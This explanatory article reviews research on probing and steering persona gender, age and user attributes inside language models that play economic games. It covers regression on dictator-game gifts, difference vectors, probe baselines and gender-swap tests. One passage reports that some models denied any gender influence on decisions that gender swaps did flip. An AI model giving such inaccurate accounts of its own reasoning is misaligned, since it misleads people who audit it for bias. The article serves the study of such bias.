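# Probing and steering gender and other social variables inside language models that play economic games

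## Economic games, assigned personas and hidden states

In a typical trial, a researcher tells a large language model that it is a 35-year-old woman playing a game with a stranger. Each player starts with $20. The model receives another $20 and decides how much of it to give to the stranger, who must accept the amount. If the model gives $10, both players finish with $30. Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, ran a thousand such trials, each with a randomly drawn gender and age.

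A persona is the character that a prompt assigns to a model. By comparing choices across many personas, researchers can test whether those labeled "female" give more than those labeled "male". Work from 2025 and 2026 also examines the numbers that the model computes between reading the prompt and writing the answer. Researchers search these numbers for a trace of the persona's gender, age or character traits, then alter the trace and check whether the choice changes. Ma, who studies nonprofits and philanthropy at the University of Texas at Austin, applied the whole procedure to gender in this one game. *Sociological Methodology* published the peer-reviewed version, *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, in February 2026.

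Such methods can be used, for example, to audit whether an applicant's gender or race affects the result when a model helps sort applications. Auditors can swap names or pronouns in the text, but this also changes the wording, and it can't be done when the text doesn't explicitly mention gender. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an alternative that leaves each text unchanged and turns the gender or race signal inside the model up or down in small steps.

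Some social scientists use language models in place of human subjects because simulated experiments are fast and cheap, but the models are unreliable substitutes. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, compared models with people in the same kind of game and found that giving a model a human-like identity in the prompt does not make it behave like a human. Rewording the prompt is a poor way to find out why, since it changes style, content and persona all at once. Researchers can at least look inside the model to check whether it has a stable representation of gender and whether that representation affects its computation. Ma calls this internal representational validity. A model could pass this check and still lack external validity, which requires its behaviour to match that of the people it is supposed to simulate.

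Palmer (2025), a Federal Reserve Board paper, reports that adding vectors inside a model reliably pushes its choices in allocation games towards keeping more money, while persona prompts have a more limited effect. Probing and steering require access to a model's internal numbers, so researchers can do them only with models whose weights they can download, or with the developer's help.

### The rules of the games

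Economists use economic games to measure how much people care about what happens to others, and *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) notes that most areas of psychology use them too. In each game, players make a simple choice, often a single number, which researchers can compare with the choice of a player who cares only about money. *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) sets out the standard rules.

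In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a recipient, who makes no decisions. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. Most human subjects give something, and researchers usually treat the amount as a measure of altruism, although a dislike of inequality or a wish to follow a norm could produce the same gift. In Ma's version, unlike the usual one, the recipient also starts with money, and in some trials the dictator can also take up to $20 from the recipient.

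In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum such as $100. They keep the proposed split if the responder accepts it, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would make the smallest positive offer. Real responders often refuse low offers. A generous offer is therefore harder to interpret than in the Dictator Game, because fear of refusal alone could explain it.

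In the Trust Game, an investor sends any part of a sum to a trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. Sending $100 creates $300 to share, but a selfish trustee returns nothing, and an investor who expects this sends nothing. Bartoš and Levely report that in experiments with people, investors send about half of their money and trustees return about 37 per cent of what they receive, which works out at roughly $1.11 for each dollar sent.

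The Public Goods Game usually involves three or more players. Each chooses how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number larger than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among them. Suppose four players have $20 each and the pot doubles. If they all contribute everything, each ends with $40 instead of the $20 they would have if nobody contributed. But each dollar a player contributes returns only 50 cents to that player, so a player who cares only about their own money contributes nothing.

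With two players, the same structure becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If each starts with $10 and the pot grows by half, mutual cooperation gives each $15 and mutual defection leaves each with $10. If only one cooperates, the cooperator ends with $7.50 and the defector with $17.50. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so a selfish player defects. The exact payoffs vary between studies. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had the model Qwen 2.5-7B play all of these games except the Public Goods Game, and they set the payoff for mutual defection at zero.

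### Whose gender is at issue

In experiments like these, "gender" can mean the gender of any of four people. In Ma's trials, it is the gender of the persona, the character that the model plays. The preprint of Ma's earlier behavioural study, *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024), gives the prompts in full. They open with "You are an individual living in the United States with this profile", followed by the profile. The later study simplifies this set-up.

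The other player could also have a gender, and a researcher interested in how models treat women might vary it. Ma's prompts don't specify it, referring to "another participant" and using "his or her" for the recipient, and Sun and Zhang's games have only an "Agent 2". A model might also infer the gender of the user, the person typing to a chatbot, from what they write. A game trial has no such user, since a script assembles the prompt. Finally, a model may have to judge someone described in the text, such as a loan applicant, and bias audits mostly examine that person's gender.

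Studies switch between these variables with little notice. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* derives its gender vector from third-person descriptions of people and its race vector from first-person sentences in two varieties of English. An audit that applies both vectors to the same decision is therefore comparing the gender of a person in the text with the race of whoever wrote it.

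Whether a model keeps such variables apart has to be tested. Sun and Zhang constructed one vector for the model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from others. When the model had to predict what Agent 2 would give, the expectation vector changed its predictions more than the own-altruism vector did, so the two representations overlap only in part. They tested altruism and forgiveness, and gender may work differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a vector for "I am a woman" also represents "the other player is a woman". Ma's behavioural study made a similar distinction. In one set of prompts the model plays the person in the profile, and in another it predicts what that person would do, so the same gender label describes the model's own role in the first set and someone else in the second.

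### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Ma's experiments on internal representations use Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in July 2024. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,256. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers that can be pictured as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with 4,096 axes.

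These vectors then pass through 32 layers, each of which has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Thanks to attention, the word "female" near the top of a prompt can affect the numbers at the very end, where the model is about to write its answer. A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there. If $r^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at some position, the next layer receives

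$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{perceptron output}.$$

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. A hidden state is the value of that vector at one layer and one position. For a 300-token prompt, the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B contain about 39 million numbers across its 32 layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. When the dollar amount comes next, the hidden state at the final position determines how likely "0" is compared with "10".

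A layer's additions to the stream tend to remain there for later layers, as does a vector that a researcher adds. Ma therefore argues that a small change at an early layer has a fairly predictable effect on the decision. But later layers also compute their own outputs from the altered stream, and those outputs need not change in proportion, so only an experiment can show the effect of a given change.

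### Concepts as directions

The model can store a distinction, such as whether the persona is a woman, as a direction in the space of all 4,096 numbers in the stream rather than in a single number. Each part of a layer begins by taking weighted sums of these numbers, and a weighted sum measures how far a vector extends in one direction. Later layers can therefore detect a distinction stored this way with very little computation. A space of 4,096 dimensions also has room for a great many directions that hardly interfere with one another.

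A simple way to look for such a direction is to average the hidden states from trials with a female persona and subtract the average from trials with a male persona. The result is a difference vector. If the trials vary age and everything else at random, those other influences roughly cancel out.

Sociologists had already applied the same idea to word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear around it in a large body of text. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) used them in *The Geometry of Culture* to study how a culture classifies things. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" and adding the result to "queen" gives a point close to "king". They built dimensions for class and race in the same way, from pairs such as rich and poor or black and white, and then measured where other words fall along each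 dimension. Dimensions with unrelated meanings were nearly at right angles.

Word embeddings are poorly suited to experiments on personas because they give a word the same vector in every sentence. These experiments need a representation that can change with the persona. In a model like Llama, the hidden state at the word "participant" can differ depending on whether the persona a few lines above is a man or a woman.

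The idea that concepts are directions is still a hypothesis and has to be tested for each concept. Ma cites research in which models represent good versus bad along a single line but use several dimensions for the days of the week. Kozlowski and colleagues treated race as multidimensional in their embeddings. Sun and Zhang suspect that altruism and selfishness lie on different axes rather than at opposite ends of one. A female-minus-male vector always exists because any two averages have a difference, so its existence by itself is not evidence that the model represents gender along one line.

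### Reading a direction and intervening on it

Once researchers have a direction, they can do two quite different things with it. Sun and Zhang give a formula for each. To read the direction, they take a hidden state $a$ and compute its dot product with the vector $x$:

$$s = \langle a, x \rangle.$$

This gives a score for how strongly the hidden state points along $x$, and the model's computation goes on undisturbed. To intervene, they replace the hidden state with

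$$\tilde{a} = a + \beta x$$

and let the model continue from there. This is steering, and $\beta$ is the steering coefficient: its size sets the strength of the change, and a negative value pushes the opposite way. In a space of only two dimensions, with $a = (3, 1)$ and $x = (1, 0)$, the reading is 3, and steering with a coefficient of 2 turns the hidden state into $(5, 1)$.

Adding vectors to steer a model goes back to image generators, where researchers found directions that made a face smile. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) developed a version for text that needs no training and can work with only two prompts. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the difference while the model continued a different text. After "I hate you because", the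 unaltered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. In a more systematic test on GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings raised the share of continuations with wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent at the best layer. Ma used the same basic operation but derived the vectors from averages over many randomised trials.

If a probe can predict the persona's gender from the model's hidden states, those states differ with gender. This is expected when the prompt contains the word "female", and the model may not use the difference when it chooses an amount. Steering can show that adding the vector changes the choice. That doesn't establish that the model uses the same direction in its ordinary decisions, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb the model somehow.

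*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a formal model that makes the gap between a persona and an added vector easier to see. It treats the hidden state as

$$h = g(x, z) + \epsilon,$$

where $x$ now stands for the prompt, $z$ for the persona and $\epsilon$ for noise. Steering adds a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a coefficient, in the hope of imitating a change in $z$. But the effect of the persona, $g(x, z)$, can depend on the prompt, whereas $v$ stays the same. The imitation can be exact only if switching the persona from male to female shifts the hidden state in the same way in every prompt. A vector from trials in which the dictator can only give may therefore be the wrong one for trials in which the dictator can also take, and a different game is a larger step still.

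## How a gender or age label changes a model's choices

Before searching the model for the cause of a gender effect, Ma measured the size of the effect from behaviour alone, leaving the hidden states untouched. In each of the 1,000 trials, a script randomly chose the persona's gender, an age from 20 to 60, whether the dictator could only give or could also take, and whether the dictator would meet the recipient, a stranger, after the game.

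Each trial also included an arithmetic check, in which the model had to state how much money both players would end up with. Llama-3.1-8B got this right in 571 trials, and Ma analysed only those. The dictator gave nothing in 200 of them (35 per cent) and $10 in the other 371 (65 per cent). The dictator could have taken money in 237 of the 571 trials but never did.

Because there were only two outcomes, Ma used logistic regression, which estimates how each variable changes the chance of a gift while holding the others fixed.

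| Variable | Coefficient | 95% interval | p | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator can only give | 1.059 | 0.696 to 1.423 | < .001 | 2.88 |
| Dictator will meet the recipient | 0.815 | 0.439 to 1.192 | < .001 | 2.26 |
| Female persona | 0.211 | −0.153 to 0.575 | .256 | 1.24 |
| Age, per year | 0.001 | −0.015 to 0.017 | .901 | 1.00 |

The coefficients are in log-odds. The odds of a gift are the probability of giving divided by the probability of not giving, so 371 gifts and 200 refusals mean odds of 1.86. A coefficient $b$ adds $b$ to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^b$. For the give-only version, the coefficient of 1.059 multiplies the odds by $e^{1.059}$, or about 2.88.

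Ma's article says the model is 2.88 times more likely to give when it cannot take. This common mistake treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If the model gives in half of the trials where taking is allowed, its odds of giving are 1. Removing the option to take raises the odds to 2.88, which is a probability of 74 per cent (2.88/3.88), so giving becomes about one and a half times as likely.

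By the same conversion, if a male persona has a 65 per cent chance of giving, an otherwise identical female persona has an estimated 70 per cent chance, with a 95 per cent interval of 61 to 77 per cent. If gender made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The baseline data are therefore consistent with both no gender effect and a fairly substantial one.

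The age coefficient is weaker evidence of no effect than it appears, because it measures the effect of a single year. Over the 40 years between the youngest and oldest personas, the interval runs from −0.60 to 0.68, so the odds for a 60-year-old could be anywhere from little more than half to almost double those for a 20-year-old.

The regression also has a constant of 0.640, which Ma interprets as a sign that the model is generous by default. The constant applies to one reference combination of the variables, and the numbers fit if that combination is the give-only version of the game. The labels in Ma's table imply that it includes the option to take, but then even the least generous combination would give in about 66 per cent of trials, which is impossible because the overall average is lower. On the give-only reading, a 40-year-old male persona who will never meet the recipient gives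 in 66 per cent of trials when he can only give and in 41 per cent when he can also take. For a female persona, the figures are 71 and 46 per cent. The option to take therefore lowers giving by about 25 percentage points, while a female persona raises it by about five.

### What the arithmetic check removes

The check removed 429 trials, or 43 per cent, unevenly. Ma randomised the variables, so each value should have started with roughly 500 trials. Of the 571 trials that passed, 334 were give-only and 237 allowed taking, the players would not meet in 329 and would meet in 242, and the persona was male in 302 and female in 269. The gaps for taking and meeting are so large that they would hardly ever occur by chance, so both variables must have affected the model's arithmetic or its ability to follow the format. The gender gap is small enough to be chance.

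Discarding trials because of something the model does after reading the persona can create a false effect. Suppose there are 100 male and 100 female personas, and 60 in each group give $10 while 40 give nothing, so gender makes no difference to giving. If eight of the 40 female personas who give nothing get the sum wrong, and nobody else does, discarding those eight trials leaves odds of giving of 60 to 32 for women and 60 to 40 for men. The odds ratio is then 1.25, almost exactly Ma's estimate. The same process could just as easily hide a real difference.

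There is no evidence that this happened in Ma's trials. But a model can state a transfer and still get the final balances wrong, so rerunning the regression on every trial with a usable transfer would show how much the filter matters. It could also help explain why no dictator took money. Arithmetic with negative transfers may be harder, and the filter would then remove a larger share of the trials in which the dictator took money.

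### The same label in ten models

Ma's earlier behavioural study was much larger, with ten models and 10,000 trials for each. Its personas were also more detailed. Besides age and gender, they included education, marital status, race, income, occupation, several other attributes and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The stake varied from $10 to $100, and the recipient could be a friend. The share of trials that passed the arithmetic check ranged from 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B to 96 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B.

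Female personas gave significantly more than male personas in four of the ten models: Gemma2-9B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. They didn't give significantly less in any model. Llama 3.1 70B showed no significant effect, so size doesn't explain the pattern. The significant differences were at most a few percent of the stake. Meta-analyses of dictator games with human players also find that women give somewhat more on average.

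Other persona traits had no more consistent effects. Personas with higher household incomes gave more in four Gemma and Llama models and less in Qwen2.5-72B. Age had a significant effect only in Gemma2-27B, where older personas gave less. In GPT-4o, none of the demographic or personality traits that Ma tested had a significant effect. Features of the game had more consistent effects. Eight models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, and seven gave less when they could take as well as give.

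When the models predicted the person's choice instead of playing the person, the female label had a significant effect in five of them. Only two of those five, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-72B, had also shown a significant effect when playing the person. Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the later internal experiments, was among the models that showed one only when playing the person. Some of these differences may be due more to the number of usable trials than to a change in the effect. Gemma2-9B, for example, passed the check 4,582 times when playing the person but only 594 times when predicting, and a small effect is much harder to detect with so many fewer trials.

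Sample size may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B showed a significant gender effect in the earlier study but not in the later baseline. The earlier analysis had 4,020 usable trials, about seven times as many as the baseline's 571. With 4,020 trials, the interval around the baseline estimate of 0.211 would have been about 2.6 times narrower and would have excluded zero, so the two results are compatible with one small, real effect.

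However, Llama-3.1-8B's average gift was about 8 per cent of the stake in the earlier study and about 32 per cent in the simplified game. Ma warns against comparing the two directly, since the personas, stakes and recipients all changed. Still, when Ma redesigned the prompt for the same model and much the same game, the average gift changed far more than it did with any gender label.

### Rewording the game

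In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how much wording alone matters by leaving out personas. They wrote ten neutral versions of the Dictator Game's instructions and ran each ten times on eight models. They then varied the amount of money, the unit, and the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before the user's message.

The models usually chose an even split. DeepSeek's V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku rarely departed from it under any variation. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok 3 Mini were erratic, and Mixtral was somewhat less so. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums.

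Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect on most models, but longer ones from commercial products could have a large effect. The system prompt of DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including models from other companies, while Claude's had no significant effect. Some of the variation in results could be measurement error, because each model converted its own free-text answer into numbers, and Einwiller and colleagues did not use a second model to check the conversions.

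A persona experiment can compare men and women fairly by giving both groups the same text, but the result may apply only to that wording. If "BTC" and "Bitcoin" can lead to different gifts, the gap between male and female personas could also change when a researcher rewords an instruction unrelated to gender. Researchers can address this by testing every persona with several neutral wordings and checking whether the gap remains. Ma's baseline varied the rules and the social situation but did not include such neutral rewordings.

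### Swapping genders in the same text

Another approach is to give a model the same situation twice and change only the players' genders. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for the Ultimatum Game, with Google's Gemma-7B as both proposer and responder. Average offers were between 46 and 48 per cent of the money in every pairing of male and female players. The gender labels shifted the offers slightly, but the model's strategy was still a nearly equal split.

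The changes were much larger in a test with Werewolf, a more complicated game. A few players are secretly werewolves who kill someone every night, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. A Guard can protect one player each night, and a Seer can learn one player's role. In *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GLM-3 play all seven players in 96 games and compared its decisions before and after swapping the other players' genders. After the swap, the Guard protected the same player in only 35 per cent of cases, and the Seer investigated the same player in 64 per cent.

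Most of these changes may have nothing to do with gender. A Guard on the first night has almost no information, and a model that picks nearly at random will often pick someone else on a second run. None of Zhang and colleagues' measures compares two runs of an unchanged prompt, so the share of changes due to chance is unknown. The model's written reasoning is better evidence that gender affects its choices. In one example the Guard protects a player because he is the only other man, and in another a werewolf kills a player partly because she is female. The model clearly can use gender in this game, but the changed decisions don't show how often it does.

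Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, controlled for chance much more tightly. They had a DeepSeek model generate dilemmas in Chinese about family, work, education and citizenship, and kept 3,600 that human annotators had approved. In each dilemma, two people propose decisions that favour different values, such as security or achievement. In one version, a man proposes the first decision and a woman the second. Another version swaps the genders and changes nothing else. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, and Qwen2.5-7B gave almost identical answers when they ran it three times on the same prompts. They also presented the two decisions in both orders, so that a preference for whichever came first would not look like a gender effect.

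| Model | Decisions that flipped after the swap | Flips that favoured the woman's proposal | Net lean towards the woman's proposal | Flips with a "No Influence" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 85% | 5.1 points | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 97% | 5.2 points | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.4% | 99% | 9.1 points | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 98% | 7.7 points | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% | 69% | 3.7 points | 7% |
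| Llama-3-8B | 9.9% | 78% | 5.4 points | 5% |
| GLM4-9B | 5.7% | 86% | 4.1 points | 77% |

A flip means that the model supported the woman's proposal in both versions or the man's in both. In every model, most flips favoured the woman, whereas random instability would favour each gender about equally. The net lean subtracts the flips that favoured the man from those that favoured the woman, so it measures the gender effect better than the flip rate does. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in Ma's experiments, had the second-highest flip rate but the smallest net lean, which suggests that much of its instability had no consistent direction.

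Liu and colleagues also asked each model whether gender had influenced its decision, but the answers don't reliably show whether it did. The last column gives the share of flips in which the model chose "No Influence" for at least one of the two versions. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max did so for every flip, usually explaining their decision by the merits of the case. Each model saw only one version at a time, so it had no way to compare its decisions before and after the swap. The Llama models mostly chose "Indirect Influence", but this doesn't necessarily reflect better self-knowledge, since a model that always chose that label would also have a low rate of denial.

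The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-Max without the question, because asking it could also have caused the flips by drawing attention to gender. The flip rate rose from 5.6 to 7.4 per cent, so the question was not the cause, at least in this model.

Flips were somewhat more common when the two values were closely related and when the consequences were severe. Liu and colleagues suggest that gender matters most where a model's initial preference is weak. The arithmetic of log-odds suggests the same for the Dictator Game. Ma estimates that a female persona adds 0.211 to the log-odds of giving, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of giving to 55 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance to only 96 per cent.

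Llama-3.1-8B shows at most a slight tendency to give more when playing female personas. Ma's larger sample supports this tendency, but the later baseline is too small to confirm it. The tendency disappears when the model predicts a person's choice instead of playing the person.

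## Reading gender and other social variables from hidden states

Even if a persona's gender barely changes how much Llama-3.1-8B gives, it could change the hidden states a lot. Researchers mainly look for gender there by training a probe to predict it or by computing a difference vector.

### Training a linear probe

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts a variable from it. Most probes use logistic regression, the method that Ma applied to the gifts, but with thousands of inputs instead of four. If $h$ is the hidden state, the estimated probability that the persona is female is

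$$p(\text{female}) = \sigma(\langle h, w \rangle + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. For example, if $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = -5$, the hidden state $(3, 1)$ has a score of $6 - 5 = 1$, which gives a 73 per cent probability that the persona is female. The state $(2, 4)$ has a score of $-1$, which gives a probability of 27 per cent.

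Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier could itself infer the gender from scattered hints, so its success would reveal less about what the model had already computed.

Researchers must also choose a layer and a token position. A probe at the word "female" needs to do little more than recognise the word. At the last token of the prompt, a probe can find the gender only if attention has carried the information there. Some researchers instead average the hidden states over the whole prompt. Researchers usually train a separate probe at every layer and report the best one, which slightly overstates the probe's accuracy if they use the same data to pick the layer and measure accuracy.

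A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, enough to fit even random labels on a few hundred different prompts. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned the variable, so researchers test it on examples they have held back, often a fifth of the total. In five-fold cross-validation, they train and test five times, holding back a different fifth each time.

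The held-back examples must also have prompts that don't appear in the training set. Ma's four variables can be combined in only 2 × 41 × 2 × 2 = 328 ways, so many of the 1,000 trials share a prompt and therefore have identical hidden states. If a fifth of the trials were held back at random, about nine in ten of those held back would repeat a prompt from the training set. Reserving some ages entirely for the test would avoid this.

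A probe has to beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common value. In Ma's usable trials, always predicting "male" would be right 53 per cent of the time, and always predicting a gift would be right 65 per cent of the time. A probe with 65 per cent accuracy would therefore beat the baseline by 12 percentage points for gender but only match it for the decision.

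### Subtracting two averages

A difference vector needs no training. At layer $\ell$, it is

$$v^{(\ell)}_{\text{gender}} = \frac{1}{n_F} \sum_{i \in F} r^{(\ell)}_i \; - \; \frac{1}{n_M} \sum_{j \in M} r^{(\ell)}_j,$$

where $F$ and $M$ are the trials with female and male personas, $n_F$ and $n_M$ are their numbers, and $r^{(\ell)}_i$ is the hidden state in trial $i$. The result depends on what else differs between the two groups. Suppose a model has hidden states of only two numbers and four possible personas:

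| Persona | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Man, 20 | (1, 1) |
| Man, 60 | (2, 4) |
| Woman, 20 | (3, 1) |
| Woman, 60 | (4, 4) |

Being a woman adds $(2, 0)$, and being 60 instead of 20 adds $(1, 3)$. If all four personas are equally common, the average is $(3.5, 2.5)$ for women and $(1.5, 2.5)$ for men. The difference is $(2, 0)$, which is the contribution of gender.

Now suppose three quarters of the women are 60 and three quarters of the men are 20. The average becomes $(3.75, 3.25)$ for women and $(1.25, 1.75)$ for men, and the difference is $(2.5, 1.5)$. This "gender" vector contains the whole contribution of gender plus half the contribution of age.

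The error matters when someone uses the vector to classify personas. A simple rule takes the dot product of each hidden state with the vector and sets the threshold halfway between the two averages. With the first vector, this rule classifies all four personas correctly. With the second, the threshold is 10, the 20-year-old woman scores 9 and the 60-year-old man scores 11, so the rule misclassifies both. It would still classify 75 per cent of held-out trials correctly if they had the same mixture of ages, so testing on them would not reveal the problem. A logistic probe could learn to classify all four personas correctly even from the skewed trials, since the first number alone separates men from women. In a real model the contributions are harder to separate, and a trained probe can also rely on a correlated variable.

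Ma prevents such leaks by randomising every variable, so female and male personas have about the same mixture of ages. The remaining imbalance shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 500 trials per gender, chance typically leaves a difference between the two average hidden states of about 6 per cent of the usual distance between a hidden state and the average. Ma illustrates the method with a vector from age 20 to age 40. Using only trials with exactly those ages would leave about 24 trials per age, and the difference due to chance would be about 29 per cent of that distance.

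Randomising can also hide how the effect of gender differs between versions of the game. Ma writes that holding the other variables fixed would capture the same effect, but this is true only if gender shifts the hidden state in the same way in every version. If being female added $(2, 0)$ when the dictator can only give and $(0, 2)$ when the dictator can also take, randomising the rules would produce $(1, 1)$, which is the correct average but not the effect in either version.

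### Probing a chatbot for its user's attributes

In an influential early application, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the user inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an older Meta chatbot, so that they could show users what it had inferred about them. They had no suitable conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write some. For example, they told the models to make the user male and let the conversation reflect it. This produced 2,400 to 4,500 conversations for each of four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

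Chen and colleagues trained reading probes and control probes. For the reading probes, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and took the hidden state at the last token. For the control probes, they took the hidden state at the end of the user's last message, just before the model responds. On held-out conversations, the best reading probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and the control probes were slightly less accurate, at 0.91 to 0.96. However, the control probes worked better for steering.

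Chen and colleagues concluded that the chatbot has a "user model", an internal representation of the person it is talking to. Their probes were generally more accurate in later layers, which they took as a sign that the probes detected more than the raw text. However, attention needs several layers to gather information from scattered words at the last token, so accuracy could also rise if the probes detected only wording.

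They also tried the probes on conversations with 19 real people. After six turns, the predictions for age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average, which is below the majority baseline. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women, so predicting "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, the predictions were also less accurate for women (58.6 per cent) than for men (70.4 per cent).

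### How much the wording gives away

A more basic problem with the synthetic conversations is that a language model asked to write a male user will probably make him mention his wife or his beard. A probe could then succeed by detecting those words, even if the model it reads had formed no model of the user. Two years later, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well classifiers could do from wording alone by training them on counts of short sequences of words and letters in the same conversations, with no language model involved.

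| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The word counts predicted about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than every control probe. The majority baseline is much too easy to beat when the text is full of clues, which makes the probes look excellent by comparison.

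Most of the clues were in the user's own messages, which alone were enough for accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. Some clues reflected the writing style of the model that produced the conversations more than the attribute. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

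Garg proposes comparing every probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple inputs, such as word counts, already achieves. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve with the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

$$U_H = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

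Earlier research predicted the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2's hidden states. The probe for the largest version explained 91 per cent of the variation in location, while the letters in the place names explained 61 per cent. If the highest possible score is 100 per cent, the probe achieved $(91 - 61)/(100 - 61)$, or 77 per cent, of the possible improvement over spelling. For places within New York City, the same model's probe explained 36 per cent and spelling alone explained 33 per cent, which is little evidence that the model has a map of the city.

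The normalised score becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. For the user attributes, the headroom between them is only 0.02 to 0.08, so a difference of two or three points can change the result completely. The reading probes recover 27 per cent of the headroom for gender and minus 24 per cent for education, and Garg advises comparing the raw accuracies instead. The floor also depends on the classifier used to estimate it, and a stronger classifier could raise it further.

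Because the floor is high, those accuracies aren't evidence for the user model, but the reanalysis doesn't refute it either. A model that did represent its user's gender would have to infer it from the same words, and a probe would score just as it did here. Testing the claim requires text in which simple clues to the attribute are missing or change between training and test.

Garg's reanalysis of earlier research on truth is an example of such a test. Probes trained to tell true from false comparisons of numbers also classified Spanish-English translations as true or false with an accuracy of 0.97. A classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49 on the translations, no better than chance, because the words it had learned from the number comparisons were useless there.

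### Attributes that the user only implies

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used a similar design to probe for attributes of the user. They built 14,000 conversations from templates to control exactly what the user revealed. They trained their probes only on opening lines. In some of these lines the user stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status; lines that stated none of these formed a "no information" class. The probes reached 100 per cent accuracy on such lines in all three models tested.

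They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never stated an attribute but asked about topics associated with a particular group, such as miso soup or beer. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. The opening lines did not mention these topics, so a classifier trained only on their word counts could not have linked the topics to a group. These results are therefore better evidence that the model itself infers the attribute than the accuracies from the synthetic conversations of 2024.

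Even when the user had stated a gender, the probe for Llama predicted the wrong one up to 38.6 per cent of the time if the conversation's topics were stereotypical of a different gender. Yet when the user hadn't stated an attribute and asked the models directly about it, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 per cent of their answers.

Some of these readings may still be artefacts. The probes were applied to conversations much longer than the lines they were trained on, and during neutral conversations the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" for no obvious reason. Like Chen and colleagues, Neplenbroek and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" before taking the hidden state. This sentence prompts the model to make a guess that it might not have made otherwise.

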